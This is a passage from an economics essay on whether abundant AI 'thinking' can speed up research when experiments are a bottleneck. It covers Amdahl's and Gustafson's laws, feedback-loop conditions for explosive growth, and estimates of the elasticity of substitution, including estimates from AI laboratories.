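The ceiling of 1.67 holds only if AI neither reduces the number of successive experiments nor shortens any of them. People who cite Amdahl's law as if it followed simply from the need for experiments are assuming both conditions. Using the law also means assuming a σ of 0.5. With the 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing and the same weight of 0.6 on experiments, the ceiling would be 3.3.

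A dispute about AI laboratories depended on this assumption. *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, supposes that AI will eventually speed up AI research by factors of 25, 250 and 2,000. Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), objected that speed-ups this large require nearly every research activity to get faster. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI does not speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 100.

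The forecasters had anticipated this objection with an example in which experiments take half of researchers' time and get no faster. Amdahl's law would then limit the speed-up to 2, but they argued that an AI could exceed that limit by choosing much better experiments. Newman replied that progress is not simply the product of such factors, but he later called his own calculation "oversimplified" in the comments on his post, because excellent choices can partly compensate for slow execution. One commenter pointed out that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" can by definition do everything a human researcher does, so the bottleneck would have to be a limit on computing that the AI could not work around. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman admits that he had misread the milestones, though he still finds the highest factors hard to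 accept.

The serial share can also change. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to biomedical research, where the slow steps include legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review. He says AI currently improves almost none of these, but they are not physical limits like the growth of a cell. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up recruitment for clinical trials by matching patients to studies from their health records. If recruitment took 20 of the 60 weeks in the example and AI eliminated it, the maximum speed-up would rise from 1.67 to 2.5.

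The size of the serial share can be used to check ambitious forecasts. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Amodei's estimate that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years is consistent with an Amdahl-type limit. For a chain of dependent discoveries, a tenfold speed-up requires that the steps AI cannot shorten take at most 10 percent of the time today, and a twentyfold speed-up requires at most 5 percent. If experiments take 60 percent of the time, AI would have to eliminate or shorten most of them.

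### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical programs on a computer with 1,024 processors. The programs' serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but the team reported more than 1,000 on each program.

Gustafson's explanation is that people with a more powerful computer seldom run the same problem in less time. They enlarge the problem, for example by using a finer grid in a simulation, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, while serial work such as loading the program does not. If *s* and *p* are the shares of time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need *s* + *pN* to do the same job. This gives what engineers call Gustafson's law:

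$$\text{Scaled speed-up} = s + pN = N + (1 - N)s$$

If thinking becomes 100 times as fast in the 100-week project, Gustafson's law assumes that the team still spends 60 weeks on experiments and 40 on thinking. In those 40 weeks, it now does thinking that used to take 4,000 weeks. The enlarged project would once have taken 4,060 weeks, so the scaled speed-up is 40.6.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas give the same speedup when the serial share is measured the same way. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson defines this share relative to the time on the parallel machine. At the old speed of thinking, experiments would have taken 60 of the enlarged project's 4,060 weeks, or about 1.5 percent. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 40.6.

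Gustafson's reply is hard to apply to science because 40.6 is a measure of work rather than discoveries. His formula, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1, has the same form as the CES function for perfect substitutes. Using it to measure discovery therefore assumes that more analysis can replace experiments without limit. The table shows research output when experiment input stays fixed and has a weight of 0.6.

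| σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's formula) | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6.3 | none |
| infinite (Gustafson's formula) | 40.6 | none |

Even in computing, the work required for many scientific problems grows faster than the problem's size, as the technical report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) notes. If the work grows with the cube of the size, 100 times as much work handles a problem only 4.6 times as large.

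Extra analysis can yield discoveries, for instance when old data contain patterns that nobody had time to look for. But there is some evidence of diminishing returns. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* describes a study by Pal and colleagues, who ran a hypothesis-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding concepts and finding new connections among them, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. At that stage, an experiment may be worth more than another round. We can't tell from one system where returns diminish in general, but a model can't obtain a measurement that nobody has made by reasoning longer.

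Measures of activity cannot settle the question either. According to the same paper, by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday and reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. These figures come from an AI laboratory, and increased computing may explain part of the rise in experiments. They also measure throughput, which does not necessarily lead to scientific progress.

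*The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts Gustafson's reply for routine problems, where AI agents let people tackle more of them in the same time, but not for frontier work. In its model, the serial part is human judgment about new questions, and physical experiments add a separate delay. If judgment took 10 of the 100 weeks and experiments took 60, AI could speed up one project by a factor of at most 1.43.

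Gustafson's reply works best where a computer can also do the testing. One example, which needs no laboratory work, is the search for the largest networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of this problem. Its log lists 192 new records between 1 January and 7 October 2026, covering 80 versions. The log is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused the surge.

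## Experiment inputs that stay fixed and those that can be built up

Amdahl's law assumes that experiments stay fixed while thinking speeds up. That is reasonable for a single project, but over ten years a field can build laboratories, train technicians and invent better instruments. Long-run progress therefore depends on how fast experiment inputs grow and on whether faster research speeds up that growth.

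### Sorting the inputs

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. To find out whether a drug taken during pregnancy affects children at the age of ten, researchers have to wait more than ten years, whatever their budget. But many experiments can run during the same years, so the wait limits how quickly researchers can make a series of discoveries that each depend on the last, not how many results they can get per year.

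If each round of research needs the results of the previous round and takes at least three weeks, at most 17 rounds fit in a year. However much each round achieves, this limit rules out the most extreme kind of acceleration, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

Other inputs are fixed only for a while. A laboratory that suddenly has ten times as many good ideas must test them in the rooms it already has, because a new building takes years. Similarly, when demand for chips surges, existing factories limit how many can be made. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of AI chips multiplies by about 3.3 each year.

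| Experiment input | What it takes to get more | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Years of follow-up in a drug study | Nothing adds to them | Never |
| Laboratory buildings, large telescopes, chip factories | Money, construction, permits | Years |
| Skilled bench technicians | Training | Months to years |
| Chemicals, plates, standard instruments | Money | Days to months |
| Yield of a cell extract, experiments per chip | Research | Varies |

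The protein project by OpenAI and Ginkgo used inputs from several rows of the table. The team could buy more plates and got a better cell extract through research, but it could not buy enzymes that no supplier sold. Whether an input can be built up also depends on who is buying it. One university can double its electron microscopes in about a year, but all universities cannot do so at once if manufacturers have no spare capacity.

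### Growth at the rate of the slowest input

When σ is below 1 and thinking is unlimited, research output is a fixed multiple of experiment input. If laboratories expand by 20 percent a year, so does research output. Complementarity leads to stagnation only if experiment input stagnates.

Suppose thinking doubles every year while laboratories grow by 20 percent a year, with equal cost shares at the start and a σ of 0.5. Research output grows by 50 percent in the first year, 26 percent in the fifth and 20.5 percent in the tenth. After ten years, it is 12.3 times its original level. If thinking also grew by only 20 percent a year, output would reach 6.2 times its original level. The faster growth in thinking therefore roughly doubles output over the decade but does not permanently change its growth rate. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output would grow by 55 percent every year and reach 80 times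 its original level.

The difference arises because output grows at the average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their current cost shares. With a σ of 0.5, thinking's share shrinks, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Experiments combine several inputs. If laboratory space grows by 20 percent a year but the supply of trial volunteers grows by only 2 percent, and neither can easily replace the other, growth in the combined input falls toward 2 percent. Total spending on experiments can be a misleading measure of this growth, because it may rise quickly while the scarcest input barely grows.

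Technology usually grows more slowly than research output because ideas get harder to find. If experiment input grows at a steady rate *g*, technology's growth rate settles at

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,g$$

The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1 percent increase in research effort. If it is 0.5 and research effort grows by 20 percent a year, technology eventually grows by 10 percent a year.

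### When research pays for its own laboratories

So far, the growth of laboratories has come from outside the model. Now suppose that one percent better technology raises society's income by η (eta) percent, and that society spends a fixed share of its income on new laboratories. With unlimited thinking and σ below 1, technology and laboratories follow

$$\dot{A} \propto A^{\phi}E^{\lambda}, \qquad \dot{E} \propto A^{\eta}$$

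One percent better technology leads to η percent more laboratories, which eventually raise technology by a further ηλ/(1 − φ) percent. If that second gain is more than one percent, each round brings a larger gain than the last, and growth accelerates. If it is exactly one percent, growth is steady, and if it is less, growth slows.

So growth can accelerate even when thinking and experiments are complements. The bottleneck argument therefore also depends on the feedback loop through laboratories being too weak to cause this acceleration.

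Existing estimates suggest that it is weak today. Tom Davidson of Forethought and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek calibrate a standard growth model in their slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025). In the notation used here, φ is −2.4, one percent more capital in research raises yearly discoveries by 0.1 percent, and one percent more capital in production raises income by 0.4 percent. Capital includes laboratories and all other equipment, so it also helps to produce the income that pays for more of it. The strength of the loop is

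$$\frac{0.1}{(1+2.4)(1-0.4)} \approx 0.05$$

which is a twentieth of what self-sustaining growth requires.

Abundant thinking would strengthen this loop. If experiments became the only scarce input, the 0.1 could rise to about 1, which would bring the loop's strength to 0.49. For the strength to reach 1, capital's effect on income would also have to rise from 0.4 to about 0.7, for example because machines did half of the work that people now do in production. These rough figures suggest that unlimited thinking is not enough for physical research to finance its own acceleration while people still do most of the other work.

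### The network model

The same four researchers extend this reasoning to many kinds of research at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They describe a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and higher income pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

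Their test uses an eigenvalue, which can be illustrated with the laboratory example when φ is 0, λ is 1 and η is 1.21. Suppose technology rises by 1 percent and the number of laboratories by 1.1 percent. The extra laboratories raise technology's yearly improvement by 1.1 percent, and the better technology raises the yearly construction of laboratories by 1.21 percent. Each yearly addition has risen 1.1 times as much, in percentage terms, as the stock it adds to, so both growth rates go up.

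That factor of 1.1 is the eigenvalue. In a larger network with more stocks, such as software, chip designs and factories, a table (a matrix) records how strongly each stock affects the yearly additions to every other. An eigenvalue is then the factor by which the table scales a mix of increases without changing its proportions. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1, even when no single loop is strong enough to accelerate growth by itself.

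The 2025 slides reduce the condition to one line. If *f* is the fraction of labor tasks that AI performs in each activity, growth explodes when

$$0.5f_{\text{general research}} + f_{\text{production}} + f_{\text{software research}} + 5f_{\text{hardware research}} > 1$$

Hardware research has the largest weight because its estimated return to research is about 5, compared with about 1 for software and 0.3 for economy-wide productivity. If AI performed the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the threshold would be about 13 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the 2026 paper, reports the same threshold but now estimates that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production.

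The 13 percent figure depends on combining tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out the bottleneck that arises when tasks are complements. Davidson and colleagues find that automation can overcome this bottleneck if it spreads to new tasks fast enough.

That remedy does not help with a shortage of telescopes. In the 2025 version, the equations for software, hardware and general research contain only labor, human or artificial, and no separate experiment input. The result about bottlenecks therefore does not show that research could overcome a shortage of experiments.

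### Three loops in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI research and include computing for experiments. The condition uses five elasticities, each of which gives the percentage effect of one percent more of something:

- *c*: the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability
- *u*: the effect of capability on the yearly improvement of algorithms
- *v*: the effect of capability on income
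- *d*: the effect of training computing and data on capability
- *x*: the effect of research computing on the yearly improvement of algorithms

Research computing covers both experiments and the running of AI researchers. Progress accelerates if

$$\underbrace{\frac{cu}{1-\phi}}_{\text{software}} + \underbrace{vd}_{\text{training and data}} + \underbrace{\frac{cvx}{1-\phi}}_{\text{research computing}} > 1$$

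A software intelligence explosion would come from the software loop. In the other two loops, more capable AI raises income, which pays for computing and data. The strength of each loop is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let φ be 0, *c* be 1, *u*, *v* and *x* each be 0.5, and *d* be 0.6. The loops contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, for a total of 1.05, so progress accelerates even though no loop is strong enough to cause this alone. If computing for experiments cannot grow, *x* falls to 0.2, the total drops to 0.9, and progress slows. A laboratory's ability to buy more experiments can therefore determine which of these happens.

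The link from capability to income looks weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The link is stronger for a single AI company, where income means the company's budget. Revenue at such companies has roughly tripled each year, and investors pay for much of the spending before the revenue arrives.

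Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, though slower loops may still be stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgments informed by Halperin and Houlden's mathematical work, so they are not independent support for the network model.

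### More experiments from the same chips

AI research can also expand its experiment input without buying anything, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, as Forethought points out. They also let those chips run more AI researchers. If the gain in efficiency multiplies both inputs by A, constant returns to scale mean that research output is multiplied by A as well, and the equation for technology becomes

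$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi+\lambda}F(T,E)^{\lambda}$$

Here T and E are the amounts that the chips would supply at the original efficiency, so F(T, E) is constant. Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, which is the same as a return to research above 1. The elasticity σ affects the speed but not whether progress accelerates, because neither input falls behind the other. (This requires that smaller or cheaper experiments remain informative, and that near-frontier experiments are not the ones that count.)

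However, the two kinds of efficiency may grow at different rates. An AI laboratory's experiments consist largely of training models, while its AI researchers think by running trained models. A faster way to run a trained model does not necessarily make training more efficient. The gap would narrow if more experiments consisted of running trained models, for instance to produce data.

We can therefore treat the efficiency of thinking and the efficiency of experiments as two stocks, each with its own φ. The same research effort increases both stocks, and that effort depends on both. We write *r* for the return to research for each stock, and we assume that both values of φ are below 1.

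| Elasticity | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | the smaller *r* is above 1 |
| σ = 1 | the average *r*, weighted by cost shares, is above 1 |
| σ above 1 | the larger *r* is above 1 |

Suppose *r* is 1.5 for thinking and 0.8 for experiments, with equal cost shares. Progress then slows down if the inputs are complements (σ below 1) but accelerates if σ is 1 or more. If both values of *r* were above 1, progress would accelerate at any σ, and if both were below 1, it would always slow down. The long dispute about σ therefore matters for the possibility of a software intelligence explosion only when one value of *r* is above 1 and the other is below it.

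No one has measured the two returns separately, but some evidence suggests that gains are uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms for the first stage of training cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A laboratory with fixed chips that relies on small experiments would therefore gain less than the large-scale figure suggests. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods because computing was growing, and would look for different ones if that growth stopped.

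Physical research does not automatically gain in this way. A better drug does not make incubators more productive, so improving experiments usually takes a separate line of research with its own return. The protein project is a partial exception because laboratories also use proteins as supplies, so a cheaper way to make them could lower the cost of other experiments.

### Laboratories need slow inputs of their own

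The economic loops depend on the assumption that a one percent rise in income raises yearly construction of laboratories or data centers by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues build this assumption into their three-loop condition. But construction also needs electricians, specialized instruments, building permits and power connections.

Suppose the builders in a field can complete only 20 laboratories a year, however much money they receive. If the field starts with 100 laboratories, their number grows by 20 percent in the first year, but by only 10 percent a year once there are 200 and 5 percent once there are 400. The bottleneck has moved from laboratories to building capacity, which must also grow by 20 percent a year for the number of laboratories to keep growing at that rate.

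Chips show that a complicated supply chain can grow fast when buyers spend heavily. But if the stock of chips kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would grow almost 400-fold in five years, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that productivity may not rise fast enough to pay for continued investment. More money also may not overcome local opposition, which they report led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

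The objection is decisive only if some input in the chain cannot grow. Training programs and instrument factories can expand, and machines might eventually do much of the construction. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models finds that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not. For physical science, robots that can build and run laboratories may therefore matter more in the long run than further gains in thinking.

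Even a strong loop can be slow. If a laboratory takes five years to build and two more to produce useful results, the first pass through the loop takes at least seven years. Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth could become explosive within six years in one scenario with full software automation, but that calculation leaves out bottlenecks. They also note that the explosion may take many decades if the loops are only slightly stronger than it requires.

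## How substitution is measured, and what is known outside AI

The calculations of ceilings and growth rates so far all took σ as given. Economists measure it by observing how buyers respond when prices change. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money shifts toward whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input can replace the other.

### The price-ratio method

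Suppose that in one city a year of a researcher's work costs as much as a year's rent of a standard instrument, and laboratories employ 10 researchers for every 10 instruments. In a second city, researchers cost half as much relative to instruments. If laboratories there employ 14 researchers for every 10 instruments, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.5. If they employ 20, σ is 1, and if they employ 40, it is 2.

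This works because a cost-minimizing laboratory gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on either input. In the CES function, that rule becomes

$$\ln\frac{T}{E} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{p_E}{p_T}$$

With data from many laboratories or years, an economist can estimate σ as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the quantity ratio against the logarithm of the price ratio. This method doesn't require counting discoveries, which is a great advantage when studying research.

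The slope equals σ only if prices change for reasons unrelated to how useful the inputs are. If a breakthrough makes geneticists more valuable, laboratories hire more of them even as their pay rises, and the estimate of σ comes out too low or even negative. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating a demand curve from market data, where supply and demand shift at the same time. Researchers can avoid the problem by finding something that changes one price without affecting productivity. Grossman and Oberfield cite Raval (2019), who used changes in local amenities. These make a place more or less attractive to workers, which shifts wages without altering how factories operate. He found a σ between 0.3 and 0.5 for individual manufacturing plants.

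The units also have to stay comparable. If sequencing machines keep their price but read twice as many samples, the price of an experiment halves, but an analyst who counts machines sees no change. And laboratories need time to adjust, because leases and employment contracts last for years.

### Why time series leave σ open

The most common approach, according to Grossman and Oberfield, uses national statistics on inputs and their prices over several decades. During such a period technology also changes, and it may improve one input faster than the other. Economists call this biased technical change. If $B_T$ and $B_E$ are the efficiencies of a unit of thinking and a unit of experiment input, the equation gains a term:

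$$\ln\frac{T}{E} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{p_E}{p_T} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{B_T}{B_E}$$

Nobody observes the efficiencies directly, so nobody can determine both σ and the bias of technical change from smooth time series. This result, the Diamond-McFadden-Rodriguez impossibility theorem, comes from *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, which goes back to a 1965 conference paper.

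Suppose that over 20 years researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of equipment, and the number of researchers per unit of equipment falls by 40 percent. The table shows how much the efficiency of researchers relative to equipment must have changed for each value of σ to be consistent with these figures.

| σ | Change in relative efficiency of researchers | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 39 percent | 1.7 percent |
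| 0.74 | none | 0 |
| 2 | up 140 percent | 4.5 percent |

All three rows reproduce the data exactly. Yet the first implies a ceiling on the speed of research, and the last implies none.

More years of data do not help, because each year adds one observation, the input ratio, and one unknown, the relative efficiency of the inputs that year. Output data add a second observation per year but also a second unknown, the general level of efficiency.

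Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that the bias follows a smooth trend. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes the problem is solved, since nobody can test it without already knowing σ. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) are more optimistic. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, they generated artificial data with a known σ and identified conditions under which an economist can recover both σ and the bias. They estimated the production function together with the cost-minimizing conditions and expressed every quantity relative to a common baseline, a step called normalization.

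But a simulation cannot show whether the assumed trend is right for a real economy. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) themselves warn that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimate. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a normalized model to Canadian data, chosen for their unified treatment of measurement problems, and found that the data identified neither σ nor the factor biases.

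### Estimates for research itself

There appears to be no direct estimate of σ between thinking and experiments for any laboratory science, such as chemistry or cell biology, though one may exist in a specialist literature.

Many studies of research productivity could not estimate substitution between inputs because they measure only one input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who survey the methods in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that researchers typically measure inputs as either research spending or the number of full-time researchers. The meta-analyses they cite concern other parameters. One finds that a larger stock of ideas brings weakly diminishing returns, which bears on φ. Another finds fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which bears on λ.

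The closest thing to a direct estimate covers all American research and development. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the σ between research capital and research labor at 0.7 to 0.8 for 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications and labor by the hours of scientists, engineers, technicians and similar occupations. For capital, they added up past research investment from the national accounts and subtracted 15 percent a year for depreciation. They estimated the production function jointly with a version of the price-ratio equation.

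Their results also show the identification problem at work. With the same data, σ depended heavily on what they assumed about technical change.

| Assumption about efficiency | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Both inputs improve at the same steady rate | 0.84 |
| Each input improves at its own steady rate | 0.74 |
| Labor's improvement can speed up or slow down; capital's efficiency is constant | 2.53 |
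| Both improvements can speed up or slow down | 0.99 |
| Labor improves steadily; capital's efficiency follows a wave | 0.79 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last version because it fits the data much better, and its σ changes little (to 0.76) when they estimate capital's share instead of setting it at one third. The highest value, 2.53, is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.92. These are good reasons to discount it. But a wave is a flexible curve, and the better fit supports the wave and the σ only in combination.

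The measure of capital is a further weakness. National accounts usually value research at what it cost to carry out, including wages, so part of this "capital" may be past thinking rather than equipment. Its price is estimated roughly, as the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the depreciation rate, so it changes with interest rates but doesn't track the cost of equipment.

Even at face value, the estimate leaves the maximum speed of research very uncertain. With a capital share of one third, research could go at most 13 times as fast if σ is 0.7, and 81 times as fast if σ is 0.8.

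Growiec and colleagues argue from their result that research may be slowing because finding ideas takes ever more sophisticated equipment, whose effective supply has lagged behind that of researchers, and not because ideas themselves are getting harder to find. If so, some of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found reflects a shortage of experiment input. This reading depends partly on the choice of output measure, because patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1 percent a year over the period while economy-wide productivity growth declined.

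In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson measure a cost share instead and, in their main model, assume a σ of 1. They analyzed 151 deep-learning models for two computer vision tasks, where the experiment input is computing. Their estimates imply that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

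Part of that gap reflects how little universities spend on equipment. According to the same paper, equipment and software account for about 4 percent of direct research spending at American academic institutions. The figure is 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics and materials science. These shares leave out chemicals, test animals and other supplies, so they understate the share spent on all experimental inputs.

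### The borrowed estimates

There is no good estimate of σ for research, so people, including Epoch AI and Kording and Marinescu, borrow one from the much larger literature on capital and labor in ordinary production. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. With each study weighted equally, the average σ is 0.9, which seems to support the convenient Cobb-Douglas assumption.

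The average is misleading because researchers do not report all their results. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so an economist who gets one will usually try another specification. But noisy data also produce values that are far too high, and those look plausible enough to publish. Dropping the negative estimates while keeping the overly high ones raises the average. Gechert and colleagues estimate that positive values are six times as likely to be published as negative ones.

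They correct for this by comparing each estimate with its standard error, the usual measure of its imprecision. The two would be unrelated in an unbiased literature, but here less precise estimates tend to be higher, by about 0.09 for every extra 0.1 of standard error. Extending the fitted line to a standard error of zero gives an average σ of about 0.5. Four more complicated corrections give between 0.43 and 0.55.

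Gechert and colleagues also adjust for differences in method. They consider comparisons across industries more reliable than comparisons across countries, and prefer estimates that use information on the price of capital to estimates based on wages alone. With these preferences and a correction for publication bias, the average falls to 0.3, and the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective.

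These corrections matter when applying the result to research. With equal cost shares, lowering σ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the ceiling from 512 times today's speed to 1.35 times.

The correction for publication bias is convincing because several techniques with different assumptions agree on it. The 0.3 estimate itself is less certain, because correcting for selective reporting cannot remove an error that the studies share, and many of the studies rely on untestable assumptions about technical change. Gechert and colleagues find that these assumptions make little systematic difference across the literature, which is mildly reassuring.

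Some well-known estimates also exceed 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated a value above 1 by comparing long-run changes across countries, but Grossman and Oberfield report that similar methods give slightly less than 1 with different data choices or an adjustment for interest rates.

### Does a laboratory resemble a factory?

Much of the substitution in factories is of machines for manual labor. When a robot replaces a welder, the statistics show more capital and less labor. The laboratory equivalent is a pipetting robot replacing a technician, but pipetting counts as experiment input whichever of them does it. The σ measured in factories therefore gives little information about whether better planning could make the pipetting unnecessary.

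Skilled factory work is a closer match for thinking than unskilled work is. Grossman and Oberfield discuss a model in which capital and skill are complements, and raise the possibility that equipment replaces unskilled workers while making skilled ones more valuable. If so, an average over all workers overstates how easily thinking can replace equipment. But a scientist can sometimes redesign an experiment to need far fewer samples, and a factory has no obvious counterpart. It is hard to say which difference is larger.

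Growiec and colleagues explain that research capital also loses value faster than capital in general, because it contains more equipment and fewer buildings. This mix of equipment and buildings is a problem for the price-ratio method. If sequencing machines become cheap while laboratory buildings do not, a biologist's response shows how well people substitute for sequencers, but they may not substitute equally well for capital as a whole. Hubmer (2020) concluded from the falling price of equipment that σ exceeds 1 in the average industry. Grossman and Oberfield reply that this follows only if equipment and buildings first combine into a single capital input that then works with labor.

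Other experiment inputs, such as chemicals and cell extract, count as supplies rather than capital, so an elasticity between capital and labor leaves out the ingredients that the protein project spent six months trying to make cheaper. Still other inputs have no market price from which to estimate an elasticity. For example, committees often award telescope time on scientific merit.

The research estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 is not far from the 0.5 to 0.7 that Grossman and Oberfield report for American manufacturing as a sector, which gives the comparison some support. But the research estimate depends so much on its assumptions that the similarity could be a coincidence. The factory evidence is a modest reason to expect complements in the laboratory, but we can't use it to determine whether σ is 0.5 or 0.9, and most of the disagreement about ceilings lies in that range.

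### A direct test

A randomized experiment could avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's price-based estimates for AI laboratories inconclusive, and suggest randomly assigning teams in those laboratories different amounts of labor and experimental computing. A funding agency could similarly assign chemistry groups random amounts of salary money and instrument time.

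As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would have to be implausibly precise, because doubling the thinking has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 2. A tenfold increase would separate the two cases clearly. If cost shares start out equal, output would rise to 1.8 times its original level when σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times when σ is 2. Hardly any agency could pay for ten times as many scientists, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the experiment could use AI labor instead.

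## Computing and researchers in AI laboratories

Without a randomized experiment, the most direct evidence on σ comes from price changes at AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu applied the price-ratio method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Experiments at these companies are computational, and the experiment input is research computing, which is used for trial runs rather than for training released models or serving customers.

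### The data

The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, although the periods listed for the four companies add up to only 25. Eleven of the observations come from DeepMind. Each observation requires five numbers, most of which the companies do not publish.

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a database on private companies | Counts everyone, not just researchers |
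| Training computing | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | Years without a major release repeat the previous figure |
| Research computing | One third of training computing | Relies on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 |
| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Much of the rest is estimated from one grade of researcher |
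| Price of computing | Rental rates for chips, per arithmetic operation | Involves guesses about which chips each company used |

Some of these weaknesses may do little harm. If researchers always make up the same fraction of a company's staff, counting all staff instead of only researchers changes the ratio of computing to researchers by a constant factor, which doesn't affect σ. The same is true of assuming that salary is always 40 percent of total pay. Whitfill and Wu also assume that humans do all the thinking, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

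### Two ways to define the experiment input

Let K be research computing, T the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of a unit of computing. The first regression is the price-ratio equation with the inputs in reverse order:

$$\ln\frac{K}{T} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

Each company has its own constant, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the result. The estimate of σ comes from how much computing per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

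The second regression allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the models. A trial on a tiny model may reveal little about how a method works in a very large one. The experiment input is then the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs close in size to the largest current training run. If M is the computing used for training, that number is

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{M}$$

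A company that uses as much computing for research as for training can run one full-size experiment. It can run more if researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and the factor x accounts for this. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

One such experiment costs rM/x. With this price and this quantity, the cost-minimizing rule becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{T} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln M$$

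A fixed x only changes the constant. The second regression is therefore the first one with training computing added as a control.

### The estimates

The table gives σ under both definitions, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Input is computing | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
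| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of computing | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions. With equal cost shares, 100 times as much thinking would raise research output about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, the other main estimate, and not at all if σ is zero.

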